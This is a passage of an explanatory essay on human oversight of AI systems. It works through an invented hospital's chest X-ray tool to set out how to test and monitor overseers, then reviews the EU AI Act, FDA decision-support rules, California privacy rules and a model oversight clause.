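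The hospital should report every measure separately for consultants and juniors, as in the validation test. It should be slow to judge individuals, because each person is tested on few seeded errors. A junior who is given one a week and catches three of 13 in three months has a catch rate of 23%, with a 95% confidence interval from 5% to 54%.

Someone also has to monitor the tool's overall performance, because doctors who see one patient at a time cannot. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that hundreds of US hospitals used before anyone had evaluated it independently. Researchers who checked it against 38,455 hospital stays found that it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false.

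### When to retrain, retest or redesign

Some events should lead to action before any measurement gets worse. Other triggers come from the monitoring itself. The invented hospital might adopt these:

| Trigger | Response |
|---|---|
| A new version of the tool | Retest both groups on errors that the new version makes, and update the list of its known weak points |
| A new junior doctor or locum | Give her practice on the tool's failures before her first night; until then, a consultant checks her results |
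| A new X-ray machine, a different mix of patients or a new reporting threshold | Re-review a larger sample and recalculate how good an overseer has to be for her overrides to help |
| The catch rate falls and the log shows unopened images | Change the screen or the workload, then retest |
| The catch rate falls although doctors open the images | Look for a new kind of error, retrain on it and have doctors escalate such cases meanwhile |
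| Unaided reading falls below the baseline | Schedule more reading without the tool |
| A group's overrides do more harm than good | Let that group escalate but not override, then retest |

The hospital should set limits in advance that allow for chance. Two seeded errors a day give the consultants about 60 a month, and at their previous catch rate of 60% they should catch about 36. If that rate hasn't changed and the decisions are independent, they will catch 28 or fewer in only about one month in 40. If the rate has dropped to 40%, they will do so in nearly nine months out of ten. A limit of 28 would therefore reveal a serious decline quickly and seldom raise a false alarm. The juniors see far fewer X-rays, so the hospital would have to combine several months of their results to set a similar limit.

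## Writing the requirement

Nobody has to follow the hypothetical hospital's tests and retest triggers until the hospital writes them into a rule that an outsider can check. The rule can specify who the overseer must be, what she must do, or how well she must do it.

### Credentials, process or performance

A rule about credentials might read, "A consultant radiologist confirms every result." It guarantees some task expertise, and an inspector can check it against the rota in minutes. The main drawback is staffing, since the hospital would need consultants all night. The rule also doesn't require knowledge of the system, so a visiting consultant who has never used the tool would qualify. A hospital can comply with the rule but defeat its purpose by making one qualified consultant responsible for a thousand results a day, almost none of which she reads.

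A rule about process might require the doctor to open the full image and record her own reading before the tool's result appears. This gives her a chance to use her skill, and the software can log whether she complied. Following the rule takes time on every case, including the great majority the tool gets right. Doctors can evade it, for example by opening the image and looking at something else. A junior doctor can also follow it exactly and still confirm a wrong result because she can't read the shadow.

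A rule about performance sets a minimum catch rate and a maximum false override rate. It comes closest to securing what the hospital wants, because a capable junior can qualify even if a careless consultant fails. It is also the most expensive rule, because the hospital has to plant errors, establish the right answers and take doctors off the rota for testing. A clinic with three doctors could never collect enough decisions to prove compliance. A hospital could also cheat by planting obvious errors, testing only its keenest volunteers or repeating the test until it passed by luck.

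### What the EU requires of the system

The EU's AI Act relies mainly on credentials and process. Its oversight rules cover high-risk systems, which include many used in hiring, education and medicine. Article 14 puts duties on the *provider*, the company that develops the system or has it developed and sells it under its own name. The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, it must also supply the system in a way that enables overseers, "as appropriate and proportionate", to do five things:

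- Understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for unexpected behaviour.
- Remain aware that they may rely on it too much.
- Interpret its output correctly.
- Decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output.
- Interrupt it with a stop button or something similar that brings it to a safe halt.

These requirements specify what overseers must be able to do, but not how well they must do it. A provider could supply a working override button, and a hospital's junior doctors could still do harm by pressing it.

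The fourth item probably doesn't forbid the hospital from letting juniors escalate but not override. It concerns the people to whom the hospital assigns oversight, and the hospital could assign the final decision at night to the on-call consultant. The words "as appropriate and proportionate" also leave room for giving different overseers different powers.

Article 14 is stricter about remote biometric identification, which means recognising people at a distance, for example from camera footage. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. Any one of them can therefore block a match, which should stop more false matches but also discard more correct ones, as with the two consultants who can each overrule the X-ray tool. The rule doesn't help when the system fails to recognise someone, because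 the reviewers then have no match to check.

The rule also sets no standard for how well each reviewer must compare faces, so two people who both defer to the system can formally satisfy it. And it doesn't apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law. These areas include the uses in which a false match could lead to someone losing their liberty.

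### What the EU requires of the staff

The organisation that uses the system, called the *deployer*, chooses the overseers. The European Commission's *Article 26* page states the deployer's central duty, which is to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". Deployers must also monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months in most cases, and suspend its use if they have reason to think that using it as instructed presents a serious risk.

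The article does not define "necessary". It leaves deployers free to organise their staff to carry out the oversight measures the provider indicated, so the competence required depends largely on what the provider wrote. Article 26 also requires deployers to follow the provider's instructions. If the X-ray tool's instructions require a radiologist to confirm each result, the hospital may be breaking the rules by leaving the job to an emergency doctor. If they require only "a trained user", the hospital could argue that a 20-minute module is enough.

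Article 4 covers AI literacy and applies to all AI systems, not only high-risk ones. It originally required organisations to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy, although the European Commission's *AI Literacy Questions and Answers* explained that they did not have to measure what employees knew. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) replaced that duty with a weaker one from 27 July 2026. Organisations must now take measures to support the development of AI literacy, but they need not guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level. The stated reasons are that the stricter duty did not suit every organisation and burdened smaller companies in particular.

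The change may matter little for oversight, because there is little evidence that general AI courses help people catch errors. It would matter if a hospital took its compliance with Article 4 as proof that its overseers were competent. The online module might well satisfy Article 4, but Article 26, which the new regulation did not change, is a separate requirement and harder to meet.

### The gap between designer and employer

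Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the Act divides responsibility for automation bias in a way that does not match its causes. Only Article 14 mentions the bias, so the explicit duty to make overseers aware of it falls on the provider. But the bias occurs at the deployer, which controls many of its causes, such as workload, tiredness and training. A hospital can't redesign the screen of an X-ray tool it uses, for example, but it decides who oversees the tool and when, and the manufacturer can't stop it from giving one doctor 100 X-rays a day.

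They propose reading the two articles together. If lawmakers thought automation bias important enough to name, the "necessary" competence and training in Article 26 should include dealing with it. They call this interpretation plausible, but courts don't have to accept it.

Laux and Ruschemeier also see a considerable risk that providers will think they can fulfil their duty just by giving notice. A manufacturer could add a line to the manual saying that users may rely on the tool too much, and do nothing more. Laux and Ruschemeier reject this because Article 14 requires *effective* oversight, which they take to mean checking whether a measure works.

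Naming only this bias also gives providers a reason to make overseers suspicious. When overseers then reject correct results, the harm falls on the deployer and the people affected. A warning could make the hospital's junior doctors reject correct results in this way.

### Proving that an overseer relied too much

Even a clear duty to prevent automation bias would be hard to enforce. A court usually examines one case, and it can't tell from one wrong decision whether the doctor deferred to the tool or misread the image. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to depend on experts who review the conditions the doctors worked under. An expert might look at what the hospital told its doctors about the bias, or check the time stamps for results that someone confirmed in two seconds.

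Sometimes people also disagree about what counts as an error. In an example that Laux and Ruschemeier borrow from research on hiring, a system selects four of ten men and three of ten women for interviews. The provider treats a result as unfair if women's selection rate is below 80% of men's, and here it is 75%. The employer may still judge the selection fair, and EU discrimination law has tended to rely on context more than on such ratios. Nobody can calculate an overseer's catch rate until they agree which results were wrong. A performance requirement therefore suits the X-ray tool, where later scans often show whether a result was right, much better than it suits hiring.

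Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that testing each oversight arrangement for automation bias could be the "gold standard", but they doubt that lawmakers would impose such a costly measure on every high-risk system. As a cheaper alternative, they propose that technical standards refer to the current state of research or include a checklist of causes and remedies that psychologists have verified.

An organisation that follows the AI Act still has separate duties under data protection law. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. In a case about the German credit-scoring company SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice considered whether the lender's final decision depended decisively on the score, even though a person at the lender could decide otherwise. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that a decision can count as automated even when a trained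 overseer who knows about automation bias has approved it.

### When the rules start to apply

The high-risk rules should mostly have applied from 2 August 2026. Technical standards and national authorities were not ready, so the European Union postponed them. Articles 14 and 26 now apply from:

- 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring, education and biometric identification.
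- 2 August 2028 for AI in products that certain other EU safety laws cover, which include medical devices such as the X-ray tool.

Existing systems may be exempt for longer. The high-risk rules don't apply to a model if the manufacturer sells the first unit before the relevant date and doesn't significantly change the design, even if a hospital buys its copy in 2029. Systems intended for public authorities lose this exemption on 2 August 2030. The exemption gives manufacturers a reason not to change a design, and it leaves open which software updates are "significant". An update that changes where the tool fails might not bring it under these rules.

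The new regulation could also narrow Article 14 for medical devices. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must specify where existing product law gives equal protection, and it may limit the AI Act's duties there. This power covers the provider's duties under Article 14 but not the deployer's under Article 26. The hospital would still have to find competent overseers, even if the manufacturer had fewer duties to help them.

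Much of the practical detail will come from a European standard on human oversight, prEN 18229-3. The German standards institute, DIN, published the draft on 7 August 2026 and took comments until 7 October (*AI trustworthiness framework*, 2026). Its table of contents lists a section on testing for automation bias, so the draft at least addresses a subject that Laux and Ruschemeier thought too costly for a general rule. The only heading on reviewers' competence concerns biometric identification. The standard is for providers, so it may do little to help a hospital judge whether its junior staff are good enough.

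A provider that follows an approved standard gets a "presumption of conformity", meaning authorities have to prove that the provider broke the law. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the Commission must first review the finished standard and list it in the EU's Official Journal. To save time, the two bodies drafting the standards may skip the final vote if the response to a draft is positive. Comments then have to wait for the next version, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). The two bodies may therefore address objections to the section on automation bias only after providers have begun to rely on the standard.

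### When the system is an agent

Article 14 fits a system that produces a result and waits for someone to use it. Several of its terms are harder to apply to an agent that books scans and writes to patients. Nobody can "reverse" a letter that a patient has already read. A stop button has to leave the system in a safe state, but an agent that stops halfway through rescheduling a clinic may leave some patients with two appointments and others with none.

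The hospital could meet the wording by making a person approve every action, even though people soon stop reading such requests closely. It could add an automated checker, but Article 14 requires oversight by "natural persons", so a checker can support the overseer but not replace her. Setting limits before the agent starts is not enough by itself, because people must be able to oversee the system while it is in use.

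The draft European standard seems to allow for some of these difficulties. DIN lists sections on how quickly a person must react and on cases where real-time intervention is technically infeasible. It also divides oversight measures into continuous monitoring, intervention after an alert and review afterwards.

Many agents may fall outside Article 14, because whether a system is high-risk depends largely on what its provider intends it to do. A general office agent that the hospital uses for letters is probably not high-risk. But the Act lists deciding which emergency patients doctors see first as a high-risk use, so if the hospital set the agent to do that, the hospital would take on the provider's duties. The original provider would normally have to share documentation and known weaknesses, but the amended Act exempts it if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a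 high-risk one. The hospital would then have to design oversight for an agent whose weaknesses it doesn't know.

### American rules that depend on the reviewer

Some American rules use the reviewer's ability to decide whether regulation applies in the first place. In 2016, Congress excluded some software that supports clinical decisions from the definition of a medical device, as the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains. The software has to meet four criteria, which Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) and Haynes Boone's *A New Era for Clinical Decision Support Software* set out between them:

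1. It does not analyse medical images or certain other medical signals.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information.
3. It supports healthcare professionals or gives them recommendations.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that she does not rely primarily on the software.

The X-ray tool fails the first criterion and remains a medical device. Software that suggests an antibiotic could qualify if it showed the doctor the test results, the patient's allergies and the guideline it followed, because she could then work out the answer herself.

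The FDA revised its interpretation on 6 January 2026 and reissued the guidance on 29 January. It had previously treated time-critical decisions as a problem under the third criterion. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), it now treats them under the fourth, because a professional who must decide urgently can't independently review the basis for the software's recommendation. This is a better reason, since it concerns what the person can do in the time she has. Covington thinks the FDA's approach has not changed in practice, and the agency still has not explained which decisions are time-critical. The National Law Review adds that the FDA will also consider how automated the software is, and that many healthcare settings could count as time-critical.

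The fourth criterion depends on what the software is for, not on who is using it. An infection specialist and a doctor in her first week are both healthcare professionals, but only the specialist may be able to tell that the guideline doesn't suit this patient. The criterion also rests on the assumption that someone who can see the basis of a recommendation can judge the recommendation. The experiments on explanations give little support for that, especially when the reviewer is not a specialist. If a manufacturer wrongly concludes that doctors can review its software independently, the software may not undergo the tests that would have revealed the mistake.

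California's privacy regulations come closer to testing the actual reviewer. They cover businesses that use technology to replace, or substantially replace, human decisions about matters such as jobs, housing and loans. A business avoids these rules if there is "human involvement", which requires the reviewer to know how to interpret and use the technology's output, to analyse that output along with any other relevant information, and to have the authority to make or change the decision.

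A manager who accepts every ranking of job applicants without reading the applications would not count as human involvement under this definition. The definition is stricter here than Article 26, which requires a deployer to assign competent people but not to show that they examined each case. But the regulations set no standard for the reviewer's performance. An employer could cite a training certificate and a log of opened files, and it has a reason to judge its own reviewers generously, because having competent reviewers frees it from the duty to notify applicants.

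### Can an oversight rule do harm?

A requirement for human oversight may make people more willing to accept a system that they should reject. Ben Green (2022) makes this objection in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, based on a survey of 41 policies. He argues that people can't perform the oversight these policies expect. The policies then legitimise faulty or controversial systems, because officials can point to the human in charge instead of dealing with the faults. When something goes wrong, the agency and the company that sold the system can blame that person.

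Green wants to put the responsibility on institutions instead. Before adopting an algorithm, a government agency would have to justify using one at all and show evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public could then review the plan and reject it.

Later research mostly supports Green's first claim when the AI is better at the task than the overseer. The support is weaker when the person is better, since Vaccaro and colleagues found that people and AI together then tended to outperform either alone. Banning reliance on human oversight would therefore remove some protection, though Green does not propose a ban.

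One reply to the complaint about false reassurance is to make the requirement harder to satisfy. If Laux and Ruschemeier are right that effectiveness is the legal standard, an organisation can't defend a faulty system merely by naming an overseer. A critic can also use the four conditions that Sterz and colleagues propose to show that the overseer lacked the time or authority to act. This moves some of the blame from the overseer to whoever arranged her work.

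It doesn't answer Green's other concern, whether an agency should use the system at all. Even if a welfare office showed that its staff catch 90% of a fraud detector's errors, citizens could still object to the government profiling them. Public review could settle that kind of dispute, but it would delay useful systems along with harmful ones. Few people would object to the X-ray tool's purpose, so the hospital can meet most of Green's objection by committing in advance to stop using the tool if nobody can oversee it well enough.

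### A model clause for the X-ray tool

The clause below and all its figures are invented. The clause assumes that the tool is wrong on 5% of X-rays and that missing one of its errors does at least twice as much harm as overriding a correct result.

The limits for consultants look lax because the hospital must be 95% confident that the group as a whole meets them. If 15 consultants each check ten seeded errors and together catch 60% of them, the hospital can conclude only that their true catch rate is above about 49%, under the same assumptions as in the validation test. A minimum of 60% would fail most groups that deserved to pass. Consultants exactly at the limits would be about 11 times as likely to reject a wrong result as a correct one, which is above the required 9.5 times.

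The limits for junior doctors apply to the whole night arrangement. On their own, the juniors would refer only 25% of the tool's errors, which is too few. The clause therefore requires the software to refer every portable X-ray. If those images account for half of the tool's errors, and the juniors refer 25% of the rest, about 62% of all its errors would reach a consultant. The minimum of 55% is more than automatic referral would achieve alone, so the juniors still have to refer some errors themselves.

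**Oversight of the chest X-ray tool**

1. This clause applies to the current version of the tool, for the one finding it reports. Each group of doctors has the authority shown here once it has passed the test in paragraph 4:

| Group | Authority | Minimum for the tool's errors | Maximum for its correct results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultant radiologists | Confirm or change any result | Catch 45% | Wrongly override 4% |
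| Junior emergency doctors | Confirm a result or refer it to the on-call consultant | 55% reach a consultant | 20% reach a consultant |
| Anyone else, including untested locums | None | Not applicable | Not applicable |

2. Consultants record their own reading before the software shows them the tool's result. This includes results that a junior doctor has referred.
3. The software refers every portable X-ray to the on-call consultant and holds the result until she decides. Junior doctors need not give a reason for referring any other image.
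4. At least 15 doctors from each group take the test, on their usual screens and with their usual interruptions. Each reads ten X-rays that the tool got wrong and at least 47 that it got right. Someone who had no part in buying the tool chooses the errors, in the proportions in which the tool makes them. The hospital reports each group separately, and a group passes only if the 95% confidence limit for each rate is within the limit in the table.
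5. Each group retakes the test every year. It also does so before it oversees a new version of the tool, a new X-ray machine or a new reporting threshold. Consultants retake it if they catch 28 or fewer of 60 seeded errors in a month. If the tool's error rate falls below 4% or rises above 8%, the hospital recalculates the limits and retests both groups.
6. A new doctor practises on the tool's known failures before her first shift as an overseer. Until then, a consultant checks her results.
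7. If no qualified overseer is on duty, or the on-call consultant does not answer within 30 minutes, the doctor contacts the hospital's remote reading service. Until a radiologist has read the image, a result of "finding" is a reason to treat the case as urgent, and a result of "no finding" is not a reason to send anyone home.
8. If the consultants fail the test, the hospital stops using the tool until it has changed the oversight design and they have passed. If only the junior doctors fail, it stops using the tool at night.
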